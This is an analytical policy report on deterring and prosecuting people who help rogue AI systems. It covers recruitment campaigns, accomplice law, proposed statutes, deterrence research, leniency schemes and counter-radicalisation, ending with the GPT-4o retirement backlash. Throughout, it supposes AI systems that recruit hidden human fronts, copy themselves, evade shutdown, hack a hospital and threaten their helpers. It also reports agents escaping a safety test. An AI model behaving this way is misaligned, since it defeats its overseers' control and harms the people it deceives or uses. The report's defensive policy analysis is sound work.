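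In July 2026 Australia launched an A$2.55 million national campaign against money mule recruitment, according to Crime Stoppers Australia's *‘Money trap’ national campaign targets money mule recruitment* (2026). The organisers plan to work with universities, migration agents and employers to reach people before a recruiter does, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Crime Stoppers anti money laundering campaign*. The campaign's warnings about fake job adverts and easy money would apply equally to an AI recruiting people to move funds, but not to one recruiting them to collect a parcel.

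It is unclear what such campaigns should say about the law. Participants in the study by Jeffreson and colleagues recommended mentioning personal consequences, such as being unable to get a bank account or a mortgage, because criminality can feel abstract. The British police adverts stressed that the activity was illegal, and they seem to have worked. Their different audiences may explain this. Someone searching for a booter already knows he wants to attack somebody, while Linda thought she was a translator and would have assumed a warning about crime was meant for other people.

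### The recruiter's advantage

Even a very successful campaign may leave a recruiter with plenty of candidates. Suppose 10,000 people see an advert and 3 per cent respond. If a campaign halves the response, the number of replies falls from 300 to 150, but the recruiter may need only one.

Most people who respond to a misaligned AI's request for help will later drop out. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of going through with the job, the value of a public education campaign depends on how many people the AI's project needs.

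| Helpers the project needs | Chance of finding enough among 300 responses | Chance among 150 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 5 | 72% | 18% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.1% |

The campaign barely affects a project that needs only one person, but it could stop a project that needs five. Education is therefore a better defence against an AI that needs a new person to act as its front for every few servers than against an AI looking for a single engineer.

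A recruiter can also pay to reach more people. Replacing the 150 lost responses would cost around €900 at about €6 a click, the price in the second Dutch Instagram campaign. This is a small obstacle for an AI with money, but a larger one if it needs people who speak a particular language or live in a particular town.

Education could do more by increasing the number of people who report the advert. If one viewer in 10,000 reports it on average, the chance of at least one report from 10,000 viewers is 63 per cent. If a campaign persuades four more in every 10,000 to report it, the chance rises to over 99 per cent.

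The speed of reporting also matters, because a report is most useful before anyone has agreed to help. Rozema and Davis found that the first report of an imitation email came before the first click in 36 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the training group. Once someone reports the email, an employer can delete it from everyone else's inbox. A gig platform could similarly remove a task, but nobody can recall private messages that an AI has sent through many different services.

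It is less clear how to get more people to report. Jensen and colleagues cite a month-long campaign in Australia and New Zealand that increased reports of consumer fraud, but the training courses that Rozema and Davis tested did not significantly increase reporting. People who report once often do it again. In Hydari and colleagues' university data, employees who had reported one email reported the next one 43 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for other employees. A gig platform might therefore benefit more from a few hundred experienced workers who know what to look for and get quick answers to their reports than from a poster that everyone sees once.

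## Can criminal law deter people from knowingly helping an autonomous AI?

The British adverts about booters relied on the simple fact that the attacks are illegal. Police have no equally simple message for someone thinking of helping a rogue AI. Neither the US nor England seems to have a specific offence of helping an AI system, so prosecutors would have to use laws meant for people who help other people.

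Suppose Tom, the web designer in Leeds, discovers that his client Daniel Weiss is a rogue AI. He needs the income, so he keeps renting servers for the AI, which pays for them with money it earned lawfully. The AI tells him that it will use the servers to break into a hospital's computers and copy patient records, and it does. If Weiss were a human hacker, Tom would probably be guilty as his accomplice.

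### Why Tom may not be an accomplice

An accomplice's guilt depends on a crime committed by someone else, called the principal. Krook explains that under English law, prosecutors must prove that the accomplice helped or encouraged the principal, meant to do so, and knew the facts that made the principal's act a crime. Slight encouragement can be enough. In a 1997 case, the Court of Appeal thought it would be enough to say "oh goody" to a man who announced that he was going to kill your wife. US federal law also punishes people who aid a federal crime as if they had committed it themselves.

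In both countries, a person can be guilty of assisting only if there is a crime to assist. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime when a person does it, but an AI is not a legal person. On a strict reading, nobody committed a crime against the hospital, so Tom had no crime to assist.

Krook is more optimistic about convicting helpers. He points out that an accessory can be guilty even if the principal is not, and thinks this holds when the principal is an AI. But courts developed that rule for human principals, such as those who had fled or died before trial. It is uncertain whether they would extend it to a crime that no person carried out.

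Conspiracy has a similar obstacle, because it requires an agreement between at least two people. US federal courts have refused to convict defendants whose only partner was an undercover officer, since the officer only pretended to agree. The law seems even less likely to count an AI as a partner. Matthew Knoot, who hosted laptops in Nashville, did have human partners, who were North Koreans. Tom would have one too if the AI recruited his friend and the two men agreed to rent the servers for the break-in. An AI that keeps its helpers apart therefore also makes conspiracy harder to charge.

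Another English law, the Serious Crime Act 2007, might avoid the problem, because under it a person can be guilty of assisting a crime even if nobody goes on to commit it. If the crime requires a guilty mind, prosecutors can rely on the helper's own state of mind by showing that he would have been guilty if he had done the act himself. The Act fits Tom's case well, but no court seems to have applied it to someone who helped an AI. US federal law has no general offence of this kind.

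### Other charges

The case is simplest when the helper personally commits a crime. Krook describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who told his Replika companion chatbot that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise". Police caught Chail on royal grounds with a crossbow, and a judge sentenced him without having to decide whether the chatbot was guilty of anything. A court could deal in the same way with someone who burned down a warehouse on an AI's instructions.

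If the helper does not commit the crime himself, prosecutors might turn to innocent agency, the doctrine that a person who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is guilty of it. Krook's example is Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple in the sixteenth century. She did not know about the poison and gave the apple to their child, who died. She was innocent, and Saunders was guilty of murder. When a rogue AI deceives a courier, the AI is in Saunders's position and the courier is in the wife's, so there may be nobody to convict.

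To convict Tom this way, prosecutors would have to treat the AI as his innocent agent. They could do so if he had told it to attack the hospital, but this is much harder if the AI made the plan and Tom only rented the servers, because then he did not cause the attack. The equivalent US federal rule, which covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done", has the same limit.

A helper may also argue that the AI did more than he agreed to. Saunders's friend Archer had advised him on how to poison his wife, but the judges did not hold Archer responsible for the child's death because he had agreed only to the killing of the wife. Krook relies on a later English rule that made an accomplice liable for a further crime he foresaw as possible, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence of what the accomplice intended.

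Fraud laws are useful because they apply to the helper's own lies. If Tom dishonestly tells a bank that he alone controls Larkfield Data, in order to keep his income, he may be committing fraud whatever the AI does later. This gives banks another reason to ask customers whether an AI system gives them instructions.

Money laundering charges would not apply to an AI's lawful earnings. If the AI stole the money without human help, the defence could argue, as in the accomplice cases, that no person had committed a crime.

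Hacking laws can apply to a helper who breaks into a system or supplies a stolen password, but they fit insiders less well. The US Supreme Court held in 2021 that an employee does not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing files she is entitled to open. An engineer who copies a model out of her employer's data centre might instead be charged with stealing trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison. That offence requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and she could argue that she wanted to free the AI and that nobody stood to make money.

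Wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge in many of these offences. Under the US Supreme Court's 2011 test, a person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. English courts similarly treat people who deliberately shut their eyes to the obvious as if they knew. Carelessness alone is not enough, but a student who suspects that his account is moving stolen money and asks his recruiter not to tell him anything would probably count as wilfully blind.

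### Sanctions and lists of terrorist groups

US sanctions and terrorism laws come closest to a ban on helping a rogue AI. Someone who knowingly gives material support to a foreign group on the State Department's terrorist list can get up to 20 years in prison. Material support includes money, false documents and communications equipment, most of which would be useful to a rogue AI. Deliberately breaking US sanctions also carries up to 20 years.

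These laws depend mostly on the government having listed a person or group. They would apply if a sanctioned state ran the AI and the helper knew it, but an AI acting alone is neither a person nor an organisation. The US Treasury has already had trouble sanctioning software. In 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the sanctions could not cover the parts of the software that run by themselves and nobody can alter, because nobody can own them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

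Congress could authorize officials to publish a list of AI systems, which would make it harder for helpers to claim ignorance. But an AI can change its name and copy itself, so the list would have to identify it by something more stable, such as its model files or the accounts it uses.

### Krook's scenarios

Krook's introduction sets out three cases. In the first, a user gives an AI agent a lawful aim, such as making money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register the company and organise meetings. In another, the user is anonymous, so investigators cannot tell whether the agent was following instructions. In the remaining case, a team of agents hires people on a user's behalf, and no worker knows the whole plan. The body of the paper adds a user who openly wants a crime committed and a group of users who give instructions together.

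For each of these five cases, Krook asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker would be liable. His 20 answers include one clear yes, for the user who wanted a crime, ten that depend on negligence or on what someone knew or intended, and nine noes. This count makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine noes are for the AI agent, which can never be liable. In all five cases, the worker's liability depends on what the worker knew.

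Krook proposes intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. He also proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers whose systems endanger society as a whole. Under strict liability, a court can convict someone without proof of intent or carelessness.

One of his models for users is Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal is responsible if it gets loose and hurts someone. A helper who hosts a rogue AI on his own server looks somewhat like a keeper. However, the Act only makes keepers pay damages, and a helper may not have the money.

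### Strict liability and the courier

Nadia, the courier, could not have known that her $60 parcel job came from a rogue AI. Her guilt under Krook's proposal would depend on which risk counts as common knowledge. If it is the risk that strangers use other people's bank accounts to move stolen money, she would not be guilty. If it is the risk that AI agents sometimes hire people for harmful projects, she could be, because every gig worker takes that risk with every job.

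In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million jobs served a rogue AI, or one in 100,000. If the police caught every courier who did one and each paid a $5,000 fine, the average cost would be five cents per job, far too little to make couriers more careful. Being careful would not have helped the 100 who were fined either, since they had no way to tell these jobs from the others.

Krook compares AI developers with chemical manufacturers, which face strict liability for pollution. A chemical company can inspect its pipes and train its staff, but Nadia cannot open the parcel, so her only sure way to avoid liability is to stop delivering parcels for strangers.

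Strict liability would also discourage her from reporting what happened. If she read about the plot in the news and recognised the address, calling the police would amount to a confession. Krook himself notes that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, so they have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible.

Krook also suggests that courts may come to expect workers to take reasonable care with AI agents, for example by checking where a huge transfer of money came from before accepting it. Requiring reasonable care is a much better rule, at least for a short list of well-known risks such as opening an account for a stranger. Nadia would have a defence if she had asked the obvious questions, or if there were none to ask.

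### What legislators have proposed

Several bills and proposals from 2025 and 2026 attach criminal penalties to AI, but they focus on people who build, use or supply it.

| Proposal | Who could be punished, and for what | Does it cover helping an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US Congress) | People and companies that develop or deploy superintelligent AI, or try to get around the ban | Possibly, if hiding a banned system counts as getting around the ban |
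| House Bill 4667 (Michigan) | People and companies that use AI for a crime, or supply it to another person for one | Not expressly |
| Attorney general's proposal (Florida) | Companies whose AI takes part in a crime | Not in the version he announced |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped a safety test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They say a person who violates or circumvents the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, so someone who hid a copy from the agency might well be circumventing the ban.

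The bill's scope depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. The sponsors' summary includes any AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, which might already cover today's strongest models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, instead describes systems that "surpass human intelligence" or have dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not released the full text, and it does not seem to have appeared since.

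The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4667* (2025) would impose eight years in prison, without parole and in addition to any other sentence, on anyone who possesses, develops, deploys or modifies an AI system with the intent to use it for another crime. Nichols reports that the bill's sponsor, Sarah Lightner, gave the example of a fraudster who imitates a granddaughter's voice to cheat her grandmother. The bill is modeled on a Michigan law that adds a penalty for carrying a gun during a serious crime.

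The bill's four-year offence sounds closer to Tom's case because it covers people who distribute or "warehouse" AI systems, but it applies only if they intend "another person" to use the system for a crime. The bill defines a person as an individual, a company or another legal entity, so the offence would not cover someone who stores a rogue AI to let it commit crimes by itself. Prosecutors could try the eight-year offence and argue that Tom deployed the AI, but they would have to prove that he meant to use it for a crime, even though the AI was pursuing its own plan.

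House Bill 4667 has had a committee hearing, but MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4667* (2025) lists no vote. The bill will lapse when the current session ends at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it.

In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reported that his office had not released the full text or specified what a company would have to know to be liable. Penalties could include suspending a company's business in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Legislators will not consider the proposal before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

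Florida is also investigating whether OpenAI is criminally responsible for ChatGPT's part in a 2025 university shooting. The Attorney General's Office cites the state's rule that someone who aids a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. Prosecutors are asking whether a company is liable for an AI that helped a person, which is the reverse of Tom's case.

Other federal bills address the problem less directly. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise the penalties for financial crimes committed with AI, and the law firm Steptoe lists it as introduced but not passed. A bill to give companies the means to shut down dangerous systems would impose only civil fines, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Stop Rogue AI Act would produce voluntary guidelines, Common Dreams reports.

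### A narrow offence

A new offence could avoid the problems of accomplice law by punishing the helper's own conduct, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an AI committed a crime. One possible version has these elements.

| Element | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Act | Giving an AI system computing power, a copy of its own files, money, an account or an identity, or hiding it from people with legal authority to shut it down |
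| Knowledge | Knowing that the system is acting outside the control of its developer and operator, or that a shutdown order covers it; wilful blindness counts as knowledge |
| Harm | The helper knows that the system has caused, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or major damage, or knows that a shutdown order rests on such a finding |
| Defences | Contained research that the authorities know about; a prompt report; serious threats; keeping a copy as evidence during a court challenge |

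Tom would be guilty because he kept renting servers for a rogue AI after it told him about the hospital. Nadia would not be, because she didn't know an AI had hired her. Campaigning for the freedom of AI systems would remain legal, as it gives them nothing on the list.

A safety researcher who runs a misaligned model on sealed computers and gives it a fake bank account to see what it does commits no offence, because she is the operator and has it under control. If the model escaped without her knowledge, she would risk prosecution only if she kept supplying it after she found out. Finding out can take time, as when OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had got onto the internet, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

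A researcher who finds a copy of a rogue AI online and downloads it to study is in a difficult position, because she has given the AI another computer. A research defence should protect her if she keeps the copy off the internet and tells the authorities promptly. Limiting the defence to a list of approved laboratories would make it easier for police to check, but would exclude independent researchers, who might be the first to find the copy.

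Suppose a man hosts an open model, meaning one whose files anyone can download, and rents out access to it. If one customer's agent goes rogue, the host is innocent while he knows nothing about it, but he commits the offence if he keeps that agent running after the police show him convincing evidence.

The law would have to apply to a particular agent, because thousands of other people may be using identical files for harmless purposes. An order to shut down the model itself would affect all of them, and it would be fair to punish them for keeping the files only after the order was publicly announced and they had enough time to delete them.

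The clearest case is a person who knows about a shutdown order and hides a copy of the system on a drive. The offence should cover him, even if he argues that a copy that isn't running can't hurt anyone, because he or someone else could start it again years later. The maximum sentence should be lower than for people who keep a system running. He may sincerely believe that deleting an AI is like killing someone. He could argue that to a court, which could keep a sealed copy until it had decided.

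Chatbots also make things up. A companion chatbot might tell a man who has talked to it for a year that it has escaped from its developer and needs a server, when it is still running normally on the developer's computers. If he tried to provide one, he might be guilty of attempting to help a rogue AI, because English law can punish someone for attempting a crime that turns out to be impossible. The statute should rule out such prosecutions, or it would mostly apply to lonely people who believed a chatbot's false story.

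### Long sentences or a better chance of getting caught

Legislators can easily raise a maximum sentence, but the evidence that longer sentences deter people is weak. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed that evidence in *Deterrence*, written for a report on US criminal justice. He concludes that the risk of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, and he singles out five studies as convincing.

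A randomised trial on unpaid court fines found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. In California, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people with one, but the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, that gave felons much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect.

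The other two studies looked at young people who became old enough for adult courts, where punishments are harsher. Offending in Florida did not fall significantly at 18. In a national survey, young men who reached the adult age in their state thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

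Nagin infers that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence, while lengthening a short one can deter people. A review published by NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin is less sure about the effect of speed, which is hard to measure. According to the US Office of Justice Programs, severity has little effect partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Many potential money mules don't know that muling is a crime.

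Durlauf and Nagin compare policies that have the same expected sentence, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its length. A 1 per cent chance of ten years and a 20 per cent chance of six months both give an expected sentence of 1.2 months. Among 1,000 helpers, the first policy would imprison ten people and the second 200, but both would impose a total of 100 years in prison.

The evidence suggests that a 20 per cent chance of six months in prison deters people more than a 1 per cent chance of ten years. One reason is that an arrest has other consequences, such as losing a job or the respect of friends. Suppose Tom dreads those consequences as much as another six months in prison. The expected punishment is then equivalent to 1.26 months in prison with the long sentence (0.01 × 126) and 2.4 months with the short one (0.2 × 12).

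Catching more helpers also leads investigators to the AI more often. If a rogue AI uses ten helpers and the police have an independent 1 per cent chance of catching each one, they have about a 10 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the chance for each helper is 20 per cent, that rises to 89 per cent. The drawback is that finding 200 people in 1,000 takes far more police work than finding ten.

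A new offence would mainly give police grounds to arrest people who knowingly help an autonomous AI, and make them easier to convict. By itself, it would do little to help police find them. Bank records, cloud accounts and reports from gig platforms would do more to raise the chance of detection. A six-month sentence combined with good records of who rented each server is therefore likely to deter more people than a 20-year sentence without such records.

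None of these studies involved people who help an AI. A front is useful to an AI partly because he has a clean record, so he may fear arrest more than the repeat offenders in California did. But a man renting a server from his bedroom never sees a police officer and may think nobody is watching. People devoted to an AI may disregard punishment altogether.

### Deterring the AI itself

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, examine deterrence as it applies to the AI itself. Their main example is a trading agent that manipulates a market to maximise profit, although nobody who built or used it intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. They call this a hard AI crime because no human is criminally responsible. They think lawyers have spent too long looking for someone to blame and should ask how to prevent such acts.

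One proposal is a separate system of penalties for AI agents that choose whatever best serves a measurable goal. Such an agent would weigh the expected penalty against the expected gain. If it expected to make $1 million from manipulating a market and had a 10 per cent chance of detection, a penalty of more than $10 million would make the plan unprofitable. A 1 per cent chance of a large penalty would also deter it as much as a 20 per cent chance of one a twentieth the size, which is apparently not true of people. Governments could therefore make up for poor detection with heavier penalties.

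This might help with a trading agent that its owner still controls. It is poorly suited to a rogue AI because someone must be able to impose the penalty. Officials could freeze its coins or delete its copies, but only after finding it. Many current agents also have no fixed formula for weighing costs against benefits. Krook adds that punishing one copy of an AI achieves little when a user can start another.

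A related project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law proposes building a mechanism for obeying the law into agents in advance, and punishing only people who fail to include it or who delegate carelessly. This could reduce the number of AI systems looking for criminal help, but the penalties would not apply to Tom, who neither built the AI nor gave it a task.

### Leniency for helpers who come forward

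Helpers often learn what they are part of only after they have begun, and may then think it is too late to stop. An AI could encourage this belief by threatening to send the police a record of what they have done. Some recruiters of money mules already make threats. A promise of leniency would make the AI's threat much weaker, because the helper could go to the police first.

Competition authorities already offer leniency to companies that confess to fixing prices. In the US, the first company to confess can escape criminal charges, so each one has to worry that another will confess first. That pressure would be weaker on a single helper, because his only partner is an AI that has nothing to gain from a deal with prosecutors. The pressure would return if he suspected that the AI had other human helpers, and police could tell the public that it probably has others.

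The information may be more useful than a conviction. Krook points out that an AI's messages to a worker might show that it had departed from its user's instructions, and there may be no other way to learn this. Tom could hand over the AI's emails, the server addresses and the company's bank records. He could also keep the servers running for a few days, if the police asked, while they looked for other copies of the AI.

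Full immunity should go only to people who come forward before the police contact them and who have not hurt anyone. They should have to give up any payment they received, since otherwise someone could help an AI for a year, keep the money and then confess. People who recruited others could get a shorter sentence but not immunity. Helpers who came forward after an arrest could still get a reduced sentence, as cooperating defendants often do in other cases.

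The offer would appeal most to wilfully blind helpers, who help for the pay and have little loyalty to the AI. Sympathetic helpers may need a further assurance, such as a promise that the authorities will keep a copy of the AI and not delete it immediately. Such a promise would be safe only if the copy stayed switched off and out of the AI's reach. Storing the copy would cost little, and the promise might persuade a helper to give up a server that the police could not otherwise find.

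## Can methods against radicalization reach people devoted to an AI system?

A longer sentence will not deter someone willing to go to prison for an AI system. Governments have the same problem with violent extremists, so many also fund counter-radicalization programmes, which try to change what people believe or at least what they do about it. For AI, such programmes would mainly be useful with sympathetic helpers, who could still be dissuaded, and with committed helpers who have begun to have doubts.

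### Affection, advocacy and breaking the law

In a Pew survey cited by Shipley (2026) in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, about one in ten American adults, and one in five under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Some users become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 of their posts and found that about 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model. One user wrote that their companion, Rui, would not be Rui on any other model.

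Other people campaign for AI systems in general. The researcher Adele Lopez coined "spiralism" for a belief that grew out of long conversations with chatbots and centres on AI consciousness and rights. Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, reports that she counted about 10,000 cases in 2025, though this is only one person's rough count of online activity. Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, adds that believers felt a duty to spread the belief, but that many of their accounts drew little or no response. Some believers seemed to be writing more for the training data of future AI systems than for people.

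There is much less evidence that anyone is ready to break the law for an AI. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) sorted more than 57,000 #keep4o posts into eight themes, such as trust in OpenAI and users' rights. None involves crime, but Wu was not looking for illegal plans, and people rarely announce those under a public hashtag.

Affection for an AI system does not reliably predict who would break the law to help it. A man can love his companion chatbot and sign petitions to save it, yet refuse to hide a copy from the police. An engineer might steal a model on principle without being fond of it.

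The most attached users are a small share of the total. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). With 100 million daily users, that would still be 100,000 people, though many of them may just have liked the way it wrote.

### The case of Jaswant Singh Chail

Chail, who told his Replika chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, is the best-known example of someone a chatbot encouraged to commit a crime. According to Hilliard (2023), *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, Chail formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He bought a crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika only on 2 December, when he created a companion called Sarai. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports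 that they had exchanged more than 5,000 messages by his arrest on Christmas Day, an average of more than 200 a day.

When Chail asked the chatbot whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. But it had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail said he remembered this while hiding in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, and the judge accepted that it was why he gave up the plan and surrendered. The judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital because he had become psychotic, and a further five years on licence.

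Chail was not a helper in the sense used here, because he was not serving an aim that came from the AI. His plan was his own and predated the chatbot, Sarai, which made no requests of him and had nothing to gain from the Queen's death. The case is still relevant because it shows how much a chatbot's words can matter to someone who is lonely and unwell, and how little other people may see. Chail wrote that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai.

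### How the methods are meant to work

The least intrusive method is to redirect online searches. Google's Redirect Method showed adverts to people who searched for extremist material, and the adverts led to videos that countered it, such as interviews with people who had left extremist groups. The British adverts about booters worked in much the same way, and similar adverts could reach people who search for ways to save a chatbot.

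Referral schemes rely on people who know the person at risk. Under Channel, which covers England and Wales, a teacher, doctor or relative can report a concern. The police screen it, and a panel of local officials decides whether to offer support, which the person can refuse. The support might be a mentor, mental health treatment or help with housing, on the theory that an ideology appeals more to people whose lives are going badly.

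A mentor meets the person regularly, often for months. Some mentors argue about ideology or religion, while others mostly help with work and family and don't argue until the person trusts them. The second approach could suit someone whose main company is a chatbot, since he may need another person to talk to before he can consider that the chatbot is wrong.

Exit programmes help people who want to leave a movement. EXIT-Deutschland, for example, helps far-right extremists in Germany start again, because they can lose their friends and sometimes their safety when they leave. A committed helper who leaves a group of AI supporters might face the same losses, while one who acted alone would mainly lose contact with the AI.

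Families can also get advice even if the person isn't involved. A counsellor might tell the man's sister to keep calling him and to avoid ultimatums, because an ultimatum could leave him with only the chatbot to talk to. Former believers sometimes help, because they can describe the belief from experience and are harder to dismiss as ignorant.

### The missing evaluations

Nobody knows how well most of this works. In *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions*, Lewis and Marsden (2025) reviewed the evidence on programmes that, like Channel, assess each person and make a plan for them. They concluded that the effectiveness of these methods remains poorly understood because there are still no robust evaluations of their impact, although they say they went through nearly 70,000 papers. They did find evidence about what helps staff deliver a programme as intended, including trust,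 expertise and good relationships, but a programme can be delivered as intended without changing anyone's behaviour.

Studies of exit programmes usually lack a comparison group. Even if 95 of 100 people who complete a programme stay out of extremism, 90 of them might have done so without help, because people join such programmes when they have already decided to leave. Those who drop out may also be the most likely to return, so counting only people who finish makes the programme look more effective.

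A trial that assigned people to a programme at random would solve this, but officials are reluctant to leave someone they consider dangerous without support. The trial would also have to be very large, because violence is rare. If 1 per cent of the people referred would otherwise commit an attack and a programme halved that figure, a trial would need roughly 4,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Known helpers of misaligned AI systems are far fewer than that, so an AI version of Channel would probably have to be judged on weaker measures, such as whether people stop sending money to the AI.

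### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much better experiments exist on the related question of whether a conversation can weaken a strongly held belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A randomly chosen control group talked to the AI about something else.

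Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, a reduction of about 20 per cent. In the first experiment, which included a follow-up, belief had not rebounded significantly after two months.

In 2026 the journal *Science* published a warning about the paper, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The paper had reported 2,190 participants. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 in the main analyses, and the cut was still about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper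 that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a follow-up with 2,193 people, changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it works.

| What the AI did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Argued with facts, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| The same, after participants learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
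| Tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Argued with facts, as in 2024 | 14.6 |
| Sent one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Talked about something else | 1.4 |

The AI persuaded people mostly with facts, and whether they knew what it was trying to do made no clear difference. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the arguments also reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they came from a human. A human mentor with equally good evidence might therefore do as well, though few mentors could have evidence ready for whatever the person brings up.

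### Would a devoted user listen?

Some results are encouraging. The conversations worked better on people who trusted AI, as devoted users presumably do. They also worked on people with a lot invested in the belief. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 9.8 points more among people who called it very important to their view of the world, and by 7.3 points more among those whose friends and family mostly shared it. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, a trial with 1,224 people, found a substantial effect on beliefs tied to identity.

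But everyone in these experiments had signed up for a paid survey. The man with the companion chatbot could refuse the conversation, or he could paste each argument into his own chatbot and ask for a reply. That reply might persuade him. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that an AI arguing for or against a theory could move participants who were unsure about it in either direction. He may also trust only his own chatbot, whereas the survey question asked about AI in general.

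Much depends on what he believes. If he thinks the chatbot will be deleted on Friday, or that it has escaped and is hiding from its developer, evidence can show whether he is right. For example, the developer could confirm that the chatbot is running normally on its usual servers. No document from the developer can disprove a moral view, such as the belief that deleting an AI is wrong, and the experiments did not test such views.

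They also measured beliefs, not whether people committed crimes. A man whose confidence falls from 80 to 65 still thinks the chatbot is probably in danger, and he may still rent the server.

### When the developer can change the source

The usual methods against radicalization would be at a disadvantage with someone devoted to a chatbot. A mentor might see the person for an hour a week, but the chatbot is available at any hour, adapts to what the person tells it and can keep discussing the same subject indefinitely.

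The developer can change what the chatbot says, which no one can do with an extremist preacher. It could train the chatbot to stop describing itself as trapped or asking for help, and the change would reach every user at once. The chatbot could also do some of the counselling. Chail gave himself up because he remembered something Sarai had told him, and a companion's assurance that it is in no danger might likewise persuade a user more than a stranger's would.

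Users may notice such changes and resent them. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In about 8 per cent of the posts Wu analysed, users wrote mainly about interventions of this kind, often complaining that the model had become more rigid or less capable. Users who already believe that the developer is silencing their companion would take the change as proof. Developers would do better to announce such changes, since openness about the aim did little harm in the conspiracy experiments.

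None of this is possible with a rogue AI that runs on servers outside the developer's control. Only the slower human methods would be left, and the AI could prepare its helpers for these by warning them that a relative or counsellor will soon try to turn them against it.

### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice. It first removed the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o* (2026), the company did so because some subscribers needed more time to adjust and preferred the model's style. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

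The second attempt met more resistance than the first. Users planned street protests outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that during a live podcast with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a host said thousands of messages about the model were coming in. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

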